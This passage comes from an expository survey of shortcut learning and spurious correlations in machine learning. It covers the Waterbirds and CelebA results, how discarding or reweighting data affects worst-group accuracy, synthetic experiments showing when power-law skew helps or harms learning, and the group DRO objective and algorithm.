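The smallest sum is about 138 and uses both features, with w_c at 0.46 and w_s at 0.83. Private weights don't help with new photographs, so accuracy on those photographs depends only on w_c and w_s. The table shows this accuracy for different numbers of exceptions.

| Exceptions in training | New photographs, usual background | New exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 99.8% | 21% |
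| 200 of 1,000 | 96% | 61% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 84% | 84% |

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same pattern in networks trained on artificial images of squares. The networks often fitted the minority groups perfectly in training, but then got nearly all new minority examples wrong.

Memorisation is only part of the problem, because even without private features, the rule with the highest possible average accuracy in the example would still use the background and get only 32% of exceptions right. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data with the same mix as the training set.

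### Larger models and larger majorities

Giving exceptions more weight in the loss is the obvious remedy, but it fails when a classifier can use private features to memorise them. A small classifier that cannot memorise the exceptions can fit them only by relying less on the background. A classifier that can memorise them learns the same parameters with or without reweighting, because reweighting changes neither the scores it must reach nor the smallest sum of squared parameters that reaches them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a version of this contrast. With a large enough majority and a clean enough spurious feature, the overparameterised classifier gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a small reweighted one can get less than a quarter wrong.

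They then trained models of increasing size on two image datasets, giving the minority groups extra weight. For CelebA they widened a neural network, and for Waterbirds they added random features to a linear classifier built on a pretrained network. Once the models were large enough to fit all the training data, making them larger lowered average test error but raised worst-group error.

In simulations, increasing model size hurt performance on the minority more when the majority made up a larger share of the data and when the spurious feature was cleaner relative to the core one. When the researchers removed the spurious feature and kept the group sizes the same, larger models no longer did worse on the minority. This is some of the clearest evidence that unequal group sizes alone do not cause this kind of failure.

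The effect of model size is less general than those experiments suggest. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that, under ordinary training without group labels, increasing the size of image and language models did not hurt worst-group performance and sometimes improved it.

### Why discarding data can help

Discarding ordinary photographs does change the linear classifier. If only 50 of the 950 are kept, to match the 50 exceptions, the background no longer predicts the label, and its weight falls to about zero. Accuracy on exceptions rises from 21% to about 84%, but average accuracy on the original mix falls from 96% to 84%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also found that discarding majority examples from the image datasets gave large models low worst-group error, which reweighting had failed to do.

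Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give an explanation that does not involve memorisation. They study maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side. The boundary therefore depends on each class's most extreme points, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme ones. (The "tails" in their theory are these extreme feature values, not rare groups.)

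For a case with one feature, suppose a majority class of 10,000 examples is centred at −4 and a minority class of 100 at +4, both with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The highest majority point is typically 3.85 above its centre, at −0.15. The lowest minority point is typically 2.51 below its centre, at 1.49. The boundary lies halfway between them:

$$\theta=\tfrac12(-0.15+1.49)=0.67$$

The imbalance moves the learned boundary towards the minority and away from zero, the best position for the worse-off class. This raises the minority's error rate from 0.003% to about 0.044%. Cutting the majority to 100 examples restores the symmetry.

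If the noise is instead uniform between −½ and ½, the most extreme of 100 points is already within about 0.01 of the edge. Another 9,900 points can hardly extend the range, so discarding them doesn't help and may make the boundary slightly less accurate.

When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the decision boundary tilts towards the spurious feature. In the theory, this happens when the majority groups' extreme points reach so much further than the minority groups' that no minority point is close enough to the boundary to affect it.

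Chaudhuri and colleagues also used real images to test the effect of discarding data. They retrained only the last layer of a fine-tuned network on balanced groups.

| | Worst group, all data | Worst group, balanced | Average, all data | Average, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| CelebA | 36% | 83% | 95% | 91% |

The network had evidently learned features that identify the rare groups correctly, but its last layer used them poorly. The support for the theory of tails is weaker. The features did not look uniformly distributed, but the theory assumes classes so well separated that error rates are tiny, so it cannot directly explain gaps this large.

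Discarding data also leaves fewer examples per parameter. If the minority class is 1% of the data, cutting the majority class to the same size leaves only 2% of the examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a theoretical study of last-layer retraining, finds that discarding data can raise error on both classes, and that the advantage of weighting the loss instead grows with the imbalance.

### Balancing classes during fine-tuning

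Developers often know each example's class but not its group, so they balance only the classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three ways to do this when fine-tuning pretrained models: discarding examples from the larger classes, sampling the smaller classes more often, and giving the smaller classes more weight in the loss.

Balancing the classes by discarding examples from the larger one helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, because in Waterbirds it also removed examples of a rare group. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so discarding dark-haired people raises blond men's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and only 184 of them appear over water. Discarding landbirds until they match the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of these 184.

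The other two methods keep all the data, but their worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. By the end, it was no better than that of models trained without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the minority group in the smaller class because training repeated its few examples so often. Stopping early appeared to prevent the collapse, as did a mixed method that discards part of the larger class and then draws the smaller one more often. The mixed method gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%).

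The choice of balancing method also changed the effect of model size. Among models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, larger ones generally had better worst-group accuracy when the researchers balanced the classes with a suitable method. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. This helps reconcile the earlier results, since a larger model may have both better features and more capacity to memorise exceptions.

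Some difference between groups remained after balancing. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread in their direction of greatest variation. Within a class, the minority group's spread was almost always at least as large as the majority's, and the class with the bigger difference in spread usually had the bigger accuracy gap. A wider spread would put more examples on the wrong side of a boundary, but the study did not alter the spread to test whether it causes the errors.

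### Shortcuts in recent pretrained models

Pretraining on billions of varied examples has not removed shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, with no further training. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify cars as urban or country types. The images contain two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on this test.

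Larger models helped less as more cues conflicted with the answer, but the benefit of more training data did not fade. The table shows rank correlations with accuracy.

| UrbanCars images | Model size | Training data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues fit | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When only model size changed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average. But the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, which is better evidence that size doesn't reliably help than that it hurts. Models trained on a curated dataset of about two billion pairs averaged 79% on the worst group, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation, though the models also differed in architecture.

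Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, asked 16 models to count parts of familiar things, such as a rabbit's ears. The models' accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on images edited to show an unusual number. People scored 97.5% on the edited images. When the models got an edited image wrong, 77% of their answers were the usual number for that animal or object. Rabbits with four ears are certainly rare in training data, but rarity alone would not explain this pattern of mistakes. Larger models did better in most families, and letting four of the models reason before answering added only 3.8 points. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, did worse than the best open ones.

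Text models have similar problems. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of the relevant clinical notes that mentioned alcohol. A smaller Llama model fine-tuned on such notes still did so in 32%. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues searched several commercial models for misplaced behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Because the search targeted failures, it does not show how often ordinary users encounter them.

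### Rarity and conflict are different problems

A group's accuracy depends on whether the shortcut gives the right answer for it. In the linear example, a species with three training photographs would have 99.8% accuracy if it always appeared over its usual background. Accuracy on the exceptions in the middle row of the table is only 61%, even though there are 200 of them, a fifth of the data. In the chest X-rays described earlier, a real and fairly large group also did badly, the fifth of collapsed-lung patients who had no chest drain.

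More data also affects the two problems differently. Ten times as many photographs would give a merely rare species ten times as many examples. But if 5% of the photographs were still exceptions, the balance between the two weights in the linear example would hardly change, and accuracy on exceptions would stay near 21%. Larger web datasets may improve that accuracy more because they can add new kinds of exception as well as more examples of the existing kinds.

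*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the weights of training examples to improve worst-group performance. The method increased the weight of minority groups but reduced the weight of only some majority groups, generally those with a clear shortcut, such as landbirds on land. The groups' total weights remained unequal.

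A shortcut can come from a group that is rare in the whole dataset. Murray and colleagues traced one to about 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples used to fine-tune Tülu 3, an open language model. These examples taught the model to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The dataset had too few examples in the same format where the person named was the real inventor to balance the rejections. Removing the rejections or adding true examples reduced the error.

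### Exceptions spread over hundreds of groups

Suppose the 50 exceptions in the linear example were 50 different species with one photograph each. If they all conflicted with the same background cue, the weight on the background would not change, because it depends on the number of photographs, not the number of groups. An extra exception from any one species would reduce reliance on the background for all of them, so rare groups can help one another here even when they have little else in common.

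However, balancing every group discards most of the data when group sizes follow a power law. With 100,000 examples in 1,000 groups and alpha = 1, cutting each group to the rarest one's 13 examples keeps 13,000. At alpha = 2, balancing keeps one example from each of the roughly 376 groups that appear in the sample. Balancing the examples that fit the shortcut against those that conflict with it would be enough, but this requires knowing the shortcut.

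Hundreds of groups may also be exceptions to hundreds of different shortcuts. An exception to one shortcut can then still fit other, stronger cues, but correcting one shortcut may not correct the others. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether correcting some shortcuts helps a model avoid others. They collected 124 shortcuts that mislead models answering questions about photographs, such as assuming that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic exceptions to most of these shortcuts, then tested it on real photographs for about 25 others.

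| Fine-tuning data | Exceptions to unseen shortcuts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 81% |
| Ordinary questions | 34% | 80% |
| Exceptions | 78% | 67% |
| Both | 65% | 74% |

Training on varied exceptions helped with shortcuts that the fine-tuning data did not cover, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered only about half of that loss.

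## Experiments that change only the skew of the training data

In natural data, rare groups may also be harder or have noisier labels, so comparing them with common groups cannot isolate the effect of frequency. Researchers isolate it by building artificial tasks and setting the frequencies by hand. They have done this with simulated agents, text-rewriting rules, arithmetic and puzzles. Skew seriously hurt performance in some experiments, hardly mattered in others, and helped in a set of 2026 experiments.

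### Agents in skewed worlds

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it when its actions succeed. Most simulated worlds for such agents present their objects and tasks about equally often. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built three in which frequencies follow a power law:

- Zipf's Playroom is a 3D room with three objects in it, drawn from a set of 50. The agent must lift the object that a written instruction names (alpha = 3), or put it in one of two places (alpha = 2).
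- Zipf's Gridworld has 20 flat maps with 20 objects each. The agent sees a picture of the target and must walk to it. Both the maps and the targets follow a power law with alpha = 2.
- Zipf's Labyrinth consists of 30 existing 3D tasks, including mazes and laser tag, with alpha = 1.

After training, the researchers tested each agent with all cases appearing equally often, and also on the rarest fifth of cases alone. The table shows the scores of IMPALA, a standard algorithm. A score of 1 means human performance for the labyrinth and success on every attempt for the others.

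| Task | Training mix | All cases equally | Rarest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Putting | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Labyrinth | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Labyrinth, order reversed | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On the lifting task, other algorithms also scored 0.97 to 1.00 in training. An agent that lifted one of the three objects at random would succeed a third of the time. In the gridworld, the rarest fifth means the four rarest targets on the four rarest maps.

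The labyrinth result is weaker. Agents did worse on an equal mix of tasks than on the training mix, but no worse on the six rarest tasks than on all 30. Scores also varied greatly between tasks.

The amount of practice could explain this difference, since agents did much worse on rare cases in the environments where those cases were almost absent from training. At alpha = 1, the six rarest labyrinth tasks still make up 5.5% of training. In the lifting task, any of the ten rarest objects appears in about one episode in 600. The sixteen rare combinations in the gridworld together make up about one episode in 18,000.

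These exponents are also high. Chan and colleagues compare the playroom to an infant's experience of objects, but the head-camera data described earlier imply an alpha of about 0.69 for common objects, not 3.

The study also lacks a control that would show whether skew causes the failures. Chan and colleagues write that performance on rare cases stays well below what uniform training achieves, but their tables include no agent trained on uniform data.

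### Attempts to help the agents

One possible remedy is prioritised replay, in which the agent stores past experiences and practises the surprising ones more often. On the putting task, it raised one algorithm's success on rare objects from 0.36 to 0.44. Another remedy is self-supervision, in which the agent also learns to reconstruct what it sees and reads. This raised IMPALA's success on rare objects from 0.59 to 0.66 for lifting and from 0.49 to 0.58 for putting. Reconstructing images alone raised IMPALA's success on rare cases in the gridworld from 0.24 to 0.29. Neither remedy came close to closing the gap. Chan and colleagues ran each condition only three times and warn against reading much into small differences between algorithms.

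An agent influences its own training data because it decides where to go, so it might make the skew worse by pursuing whatever has earned rewards before. To check this, the researchers set up a simpler task with one object on the left and one on the right. They trained an agent to approach the named object, and a supervised classifier to answer "left" or "right" from the first image.

| | Training mix | All objects equally | Rarest fifth |
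|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Classifier | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The classifier did no better, so poor exploration is unlikely to be the main cause in this task. However, the agent saw each object from many angles, which could have offset worse exploration.

Later work on these benchmarks has had more success with memory. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) gave IMPALA a searchable store of past situations and used a measure of unfamiliarity to keep the rare ones. Success on the rarest cases rose from 0% to 25% in the gridworld and from 5% to 32% in the labyrinth.

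However, they used only ten gridworld maps with ten objects each and six labyrinth tasks, and could not reproduce the original results on 20 maps. The rarest fifth of their gridworld is two objects on two maps, or four combinations. An agent that learned one of these and failed at the other three would score 25%. In their tests of different settings, the rare score was always close to 0%, 25% or 50%, which is consistent with agents learning none, one or two of the four combinations. The memory alone gave 25% on the rarest cases. Keeping the unfamiliar situations did not improve that score, though it raised success on all cases from 52% to 66%.

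### Power-law examples per instruction

Skew can also affect how well a model handles groups that are missing from its training data. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, studied this with instructions for rewriting text. An instruction such as "replace iss with art" applies only to the first match, so it turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples and tested them on instructions not in the training data.

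When every instruction had the same number of examples, whether a model learned to follow new instructions depended almost entirely on how many different instructions it was trained on. Models trained on fewer than 300 never learned to, however many examples of each they had, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400.

The researchers then kept the million examples but distributed them over the instructions by a power law. With 1,000 instructions, accuracy on new ones fell steeply once the distribution became uneven enough. With 10,000 or 100,000, even a very uneven distribution made little difference. (The shape parameter that sets the skew in this study is not alpha, and the text is inconsistent about which direction means more skew, so the results do not translate into a critical exponent.)

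*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains this by saying that a long tail amounts to having fewer training instructions. A strong skew can push the effective number below the minimum when there are only a thousand instructions, but ten thousand is well above the minimum.

This explanation is plausible, but the threshold Zhang and colleagues propose for it is not. They suggest that an instruction with less than 0.1% of the data, or 1,000 examples, has little effect on the model. Yet a million examples spread evenly over 100,000 instructions is only ten each, and models trained that way generalised well. The instructions' relative shares of the data may matter more than how many examples each one has. If a few instructions dominate, a model can remove most of its loss by learning those individually, with little pressure to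 learn the general method.

The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned Llama 2, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, on a harder task that added a simple cipher. With 9,000 instructions, halving the data reduced accuracy only when it was done unevenly.

### Four tasks where power-law data won

In the experiments so far, skew did harm or made little difference. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Power Law*, found that it helped in tasks that combine several skills. They trained one model on skills drawn uniformly and another on skills drawn from a power law, then tested both on uniform data, which favours the uniform model because its training data match the test.

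In the arithmetic task, each skill is an operation with a particular number from 1 to 50, such as "+3". The model is given an expression such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 and must give the answer, 2, without writing intermediate steps. With alpha = 1, the most common number fills 22% of the places and the rarest 0.44%, compared with 2% each under uniform sampling. The researchers shuffled the numbers first so that small ones were not automatically common. After 10,000 training steps, a model with 600 million parameters averaged about 82% accuracy with power-law data and 64% with uniform data over four runs.

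The contrast was starker in state tracking, where the model sees four of the 120 possible reorderings of five items and must give their combined result. With uniform data it learned nothing useful in 200,000 steps, but with alpha = 1.5 and a random ranking it learned the task almost perfectly. Success on common cases alone cannot explain this result, because 59% of uniform test questions contain at least one reordering from the rarest fifth.

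The other two tasks use ordinary language. One consists of multi-hop questions about invented people, in the style of "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?", with three or four relations to follow. The other uses synthetic school maths problems with two to eight operations. Models learned both tasks faster with alpha = 1 than with uniform data. The advantage held for different numbers of people and relations, and for maths problems with and without modular arithmetic.

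### The product of signs

To explain the advantage, Wang and colleagues analyse a much simpler task. Each of d skills has a hidden sign, +1 or −1. Each example lists k skills, drawn independently, and its label is the product of their signs. If k = 4 and the signs are +1, −1, −1 and −1, the label is −1. The learner sees only the listed skills and the label, and must work out the signs of all d skills.

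A learner that already knows k − 1 of the signs in an example can work out the last one from the label. The first signs are hard to learn because the label gives no information about any single skill when the learner knows none of the signs in the example.

Let w_j be the learner's current guess for skill j, a number that should end up at the true sign w*_j. If p_j is the skill's frequency and η is the step size, the expected change in one step of gradient descent is

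$$\Delta w_j=\eta k\,p_j\left(A^{k-1}w_j^{*}-B^{k-1}w_j\right),\qquad A=\sum_i p_i w_i w_i^{*},\qquad B=\sum_i p_i w_i^2$$

A measures how well the current guesses agree with the true signs, counting common skills more. The first term pushes each guess towards the truth, with a strength that depends on A to the power k − 1. (The second is small at first if the starting guesses are small.)

The starting guesses are random, so A is near zero, but how near depends on the distribution. With uniform data, the errors of d equally weighted guesses largely cancel, and A is about 1/√d times the typical size of a guess. With alpha above 1, a few common skills dominate the sum, so the errors cancel much less and A does not shrink towards zero as d grows.

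Suppose d = 1,000, k = 8 and alpha = 1.5, and take the typical starting guess as 1. The typical starting value of A is then 0.032 with uniform data and 0.43 with power-law data. Raising both values to the seventh power increases the ratio between them from about 13 to tens of millions. The table shows the resulting push on the rarest skill, which is p_j times A to the power k − 1.

| Push on the rarest skill | Uniform | Power law |
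|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Once the other skills are learned | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

At the start of training, even the rarest skill gets a training signal about a million times stronger with power-law data, although it appears 80 times less often. By the end, A is close to 1 under both distributions and only frequency matters, so the model learns the rarest skill 80 times more slowly with power-law data.

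### How many examples each distribution needs

Wang and colleagues prove that with uniform data, gradient-based learners need at least about d^(k/2) examples unless they use an enormous amount of computation. With power-law data and alpha above 1, gradient descent needs at most about d^(2 alpha). For d = 1,000 and alpha = 1.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the counts are:

| Skills per example (k) | Uniform, at least | Power law, at most |
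|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 6 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 8 | 10¹² | 10⁹ |
| 12 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁹ |

The bound for power-law data is lower than the bound for uniform data only when k is more than 4 times alpha. The power-law count also has a hidden constant that grows with k, though much more slowly than the uniform count does.

The theory therefore does not cover the experiments that motivated it. State tracking has k = 4, so an advantage for power-law data would require an alpha of 1 or less, but the theorem needs alpha above 1. The theorem also requires an even k, and some of the multi-hop questions have three relations. Because the theory compares a minimum with a maximum, it neither shows that uniform data are better at k = 4 nor predicts that power-law data will do better.

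The proof also gives the power-law learner the right structure in advance, namely that the answer is a product. The uniform bound applies only to learning by gradients, and the difficulty with uniform data comes from how neural networks learn. The data contains enough information, since a program that treated the signs as a system of linear equations could solve the case with 1,000 skills from a few thousand examples.

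### Three stages of learning

The formula implies that learning has three stages, and Wang and colleagues also looked for these in the state-tracking model. Training begins on a plateau where the gradient is tiny. Power-law data make the gradient larger and let the model leave the plateau, while uniform data left it stuck near its starting point.

In the second stage, the model learns the common skills, which makes the rare ones easier to learn. In the sign example, once the guesses for the ten most common skills are right, A is about 0.78 even if the other 990 guesses are still zero. For state tracking, the researchers measured gradients on sequences with one rare reordering. The gradient was much larger when the other three reorderings came from the most common fifth than when they came from the middle of the ranking.

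In the third stage, the model has begun to learn every skill, but the rare ones appear so seldom that errors on them fall slowly. This is the usual drawback of a long tail, and it limits how much skew is useful. With alpha = 1.5, the state-tracking model learned faster at first than with 1.0 or 1.25, but fell behind at the end because of the rarest reorderings. With alpha = 0.5 or 0.75, it never left the plateau.

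The useful range of alpha also depends on which skills are common. Making simple reorderings the most common, starting with the one that changes nothing, worked at alpha = 1. Assigning frequencies at random failed at alpha = 1 but worked at 1.5. Making the simple reorderings the rarest also worked at 1.5, so the benefit does not depend on easy skills being common.

A curriculum that mixed in shorter sequences also let the model get past the plateau and learn from uniform data, although its progress stalled several times. Combining the curriculum with a power law removed most of those stalls.

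However, the skew had to be fine-grained. Wang and colleagues divided the 120 reorderings into 5 to 60 blocks, with a power law between blocks and equal frequencies within each block. Learning was slower with fewer blocks. A dataset with one large group and one small group is therefore unlikely to provide the same benefit.

### Zipfian data and learning from the prompt

An earlier experiment found a different benefit of skew. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) examined how training data affect the balance between in-context and in-weights learning in language models. In-context learning means learning from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters, while in-weights learning means recalling what training has stored in them.

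The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labeled characters, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. In most sequences, the last character's class had already appeared three times, so the model could either copy the label from the sequence or remember it from earlier training. To test in-context learning, they used new characters with arbitrary labels. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters whose labels did not appear in the sequence.

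With 12,800 classes and uniform frequencies, the model learned only to use the context. As alpha increased, in-context learning declined and the model began to memorize the ten most common classes. At alpha = 1, it did both well. At alpha = 3, three classes made up 97% of the data.

In this experiment, uniform data produced more in-context learning than Zipfian data, although the result is sometimes cited as showing that Zipfian data produce it. Having many rare classes helped in-context learning. The skew also allowed the model to memorise common classes, but its accuracy from memory on rare classes stayed at chance for every exponent. A model like this can label a rare character only if the prompt contains examples of it.

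Later work supports this account. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a theory in which rare classes favour in-context learning because the model has too few examples to memorise their labels. With longer training, the model gets enough examples to start memorising these labels too. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), networks learned 100 different orderings of the same items, with alpha between 0 and 10. More skew again lowered accuracy on the in-context test and raised it on the in-weights test.

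### Shared parts and separate parts

One explanation fits most of these seemingly conflicting results. A rare case usually has something that a model can learn only from examples of that case, such as the name of an unusual object, but it may also share parts with frequent cases. Skew leaves fewer examples for learning what is unique to the rare case, but helps the model learn the shared parts sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how much the rare cases rely on the shared parts.

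The product of signs provides a simple test. Setting k = 1 gives each example a single skill, so that nothing is shared. The update becomes

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,p_j\,(w_j^{*}-w_j)$$

and no other skill appears in it. With 1,000 skills and alpha = 1.5, the rarest skill now takes about 80 times as many steps to learn as it would with uniform data, and there is no early benefit to make up for it. So in the same model, with the same frequencies, skew does only harm to a rare skill that stands alone and can be a great help to one that always appears in combination.

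Chan and colleagues' agents fit this pattern. In the gridworld, they have to memorise the way to an object on a rare map separately, and knowing the common maps hardly helps. The putting task combines a skill that can carry over between objects with the need to learn to recognise each object. The agents practised putting with only the ten most common objects, and learned to recognise the others by lifting them. They still put the rarest objects in the right place about half the time, while picking an object and a place at random would work at most one time in six. The skill of putting carried over, and the agents' limited experience with rare objects probably explains many of the remaining failures.

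The most direct evidence comes from *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which trained models on facts about individuals and varied how often each individual appeared. Learning began with a plateau, which was shortest when a few individuals were very common. After that, the speed of learning depended mainly on the frequency of the rarest individuals, so uniform data were best in this phase. The optimal skew was greater when there were more facts to learn or training was shorter. Changing the distribution during training gave both a short plateau and fast learning afterwards.

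The early benefit of skew suggests that the models first had to learn something general, perhaps how to connect a name with stored information. If so, there is a shared part to learn even when the facts are unrelated, as one person's birthplace is to another's, and skew can help at the start of training and hurt later.

With sharing, common skills make each example of a rare skill more informative, but they do not let a model deduce the rare skill. In the artificial languages of Cagnetta and colleagues, rare grammar rules needed more data and could not be worked out from frequent ones. Likewise, knowing 999 of the signs does not determine the last.

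Skew was harmful with 1,000 rewriting instructions, even though all of them share one operation, finding a piece of text and replacing it, which should have made skew harmless or even helpful. This is probably because a model could also do well in training by learning the dominant instructions one by one. Chan and colleagues' character experiment allowed the same alternative, and there too more skew led to more memorising and less use of the general method. If a model can easily handle the common cases without a skill that the rare cases need, the common cases will not teach it that skill. This resembles the shortcut problem on Waterbirds.

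### How far the synthetic results apply

The advantage of power-law data depends on rare skills appearing alongside common ones. In the state-tracking task this happens automatically, because the researchers drew each of the four reorderings independently. At alpha = 1.5, when one reordering is from the rarest fifth, there is a 75% chance that the other three are all from the most common fifth, compared with 0.8% for uniform data.

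Real groups are often different. A Khmer sentence consists mainly of other Khmer words, which are also rare in web text, and an X-ray from a small hospital may differ from the usual films in many ways at once. These examples still share some things with common ones, such as general knowledge or human anatomy, but nobody has measured whether that is enough for skew to help.

Even the rare skills in these experiments also had many training examples. The state-tracking model trained on about 51 million freshly generated sequences, so the rarest reordering appeared roughly 64,000 times. A real dataset of fixed size can contain no examples of many groups, and an easier start to training does little to help a model learn those groups.

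The labels had no errors, and in the main experiments the researchers ranked the skills at random. These choices make the comparison of frequencies clean, but they exclude the mislabelled examples and misleading cues that cause many failures on natural groups. The models were small and started from random parameters, while most developers today start from a pretrained model that may already be past the plateau. In the arithmetic and state-tracking tasks, the models had to answer without intermediate steps, which current language models can usually write out.

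Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their settings are synthetic, and they leave for future work whether reweighting real data towards a power law would help models combine skills. Their tests also measured average accuracy over uniformly drawn skills, so the 82% in the arithmetic task could include a few numbers on which the model trained on power-law data does worse than the other model.

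## Group DRO: training for the worst group

A developer who knows which groups a model fails on can train it specifically to do better on them, whether or not skewed data caused the failures. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss.

### The objective

With m groups and risk R_g(f) on group g, group DRO looks for the model f that solves

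$$\min_{f}\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,R_g(f)$$

Here Δ_m is the set of all mixtures of the groups, given by non-negative weights q_1, ..., q_m that sum to one. The inner maximum is the model's risk on the worst mixture. The outer minimum selects the model with the lowest such risk.

For any given model, the maximum falls on a single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. For the four wildlife cameras in the earlier example, equal weights give a risk of 15.5%, and moving weight towards camera D raises it until it reaches D's own error rate of 48%. The objective is therefore the same as

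$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f)$$

In practice, group DRO estimates each group's risk as the average loss on its training examples. The worst group can change during training. For example, once the loss on camera D falls below the loss on camera C, C becomes the worst group.

### From single examples to groups

Distributionally robust optimisation, which predates group DRO, minimises the loss under the worst distribution in some set around the training data. Many versions let the weight of each example change separately. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification, these versions do not favour more robust models. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst case puts more weight on every wrong answer, so models rank the same as they do under ordinary error. For instance, if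 no weight may more than double, a model with 10% error has a worst-case error of 20%, and a model with 15% error has one of 30%.

Their remedy was to change the weights of whole groups that the user specifies. Suppose two equally large groups make up the data and two models each have 10% error. One model has 10% error on both groups, so reweighting the groups changes nothing. The other has no errors on the first group and 20% on the second, so doubling the second group's weight doubles its error. For one way of limiting the reweighting, Hu and colleagues showed that the worst-case risk is

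$$R_{\text{avg}}+\sqrt{\delta}\cdot\text{SD}(R_g)$$

where SD is the standard deviation of risk across groups and δ sets how far the weights can move. With δ = 0.25, the first model's worst-case risk is 10% and the second's is 15%.

One experiment compared three training methods on Adult, a set of census records, with the two classes as groups. The worst-case error over group weights was 30.4% for both ordinary training and reweighting individual examples, and 19.1% for reweighting groups.

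*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to topics in text. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has narrowed the next word down to, so lower is better. When the training text was 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Their method sorts sentences into ten topics and trains the model for the worst mixture of those topics in which none exceeds a set multiple of its training share. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points.

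When Oren and colleagues removed the topics and let any set of sentences be the worst case, perplexity rose above 80 because garbled sentences could fill that set. In the version with topics, they subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss on each topic. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is inherently harder to predict. The group DRO objective has no such correction, so a group with unreliable labels can remain the worst group however well the model has learned it.

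### The algorithm, step by step

Sagawa and colleagues brought group DRO to overparameterised classifiers. Oren and colleagues' algorithm gave the most weight to whichever topics had the highest past losses, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues changed the weights gradually instead. Starting from equal weights, each step of their algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the m groups at random, and draw a training example (x, y) from it.
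2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on the example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Move the model's parameters θ against the gradient, in proportion to the group's new weight.

In symbols, the updates are

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell},\qquad q\leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_h q_h},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

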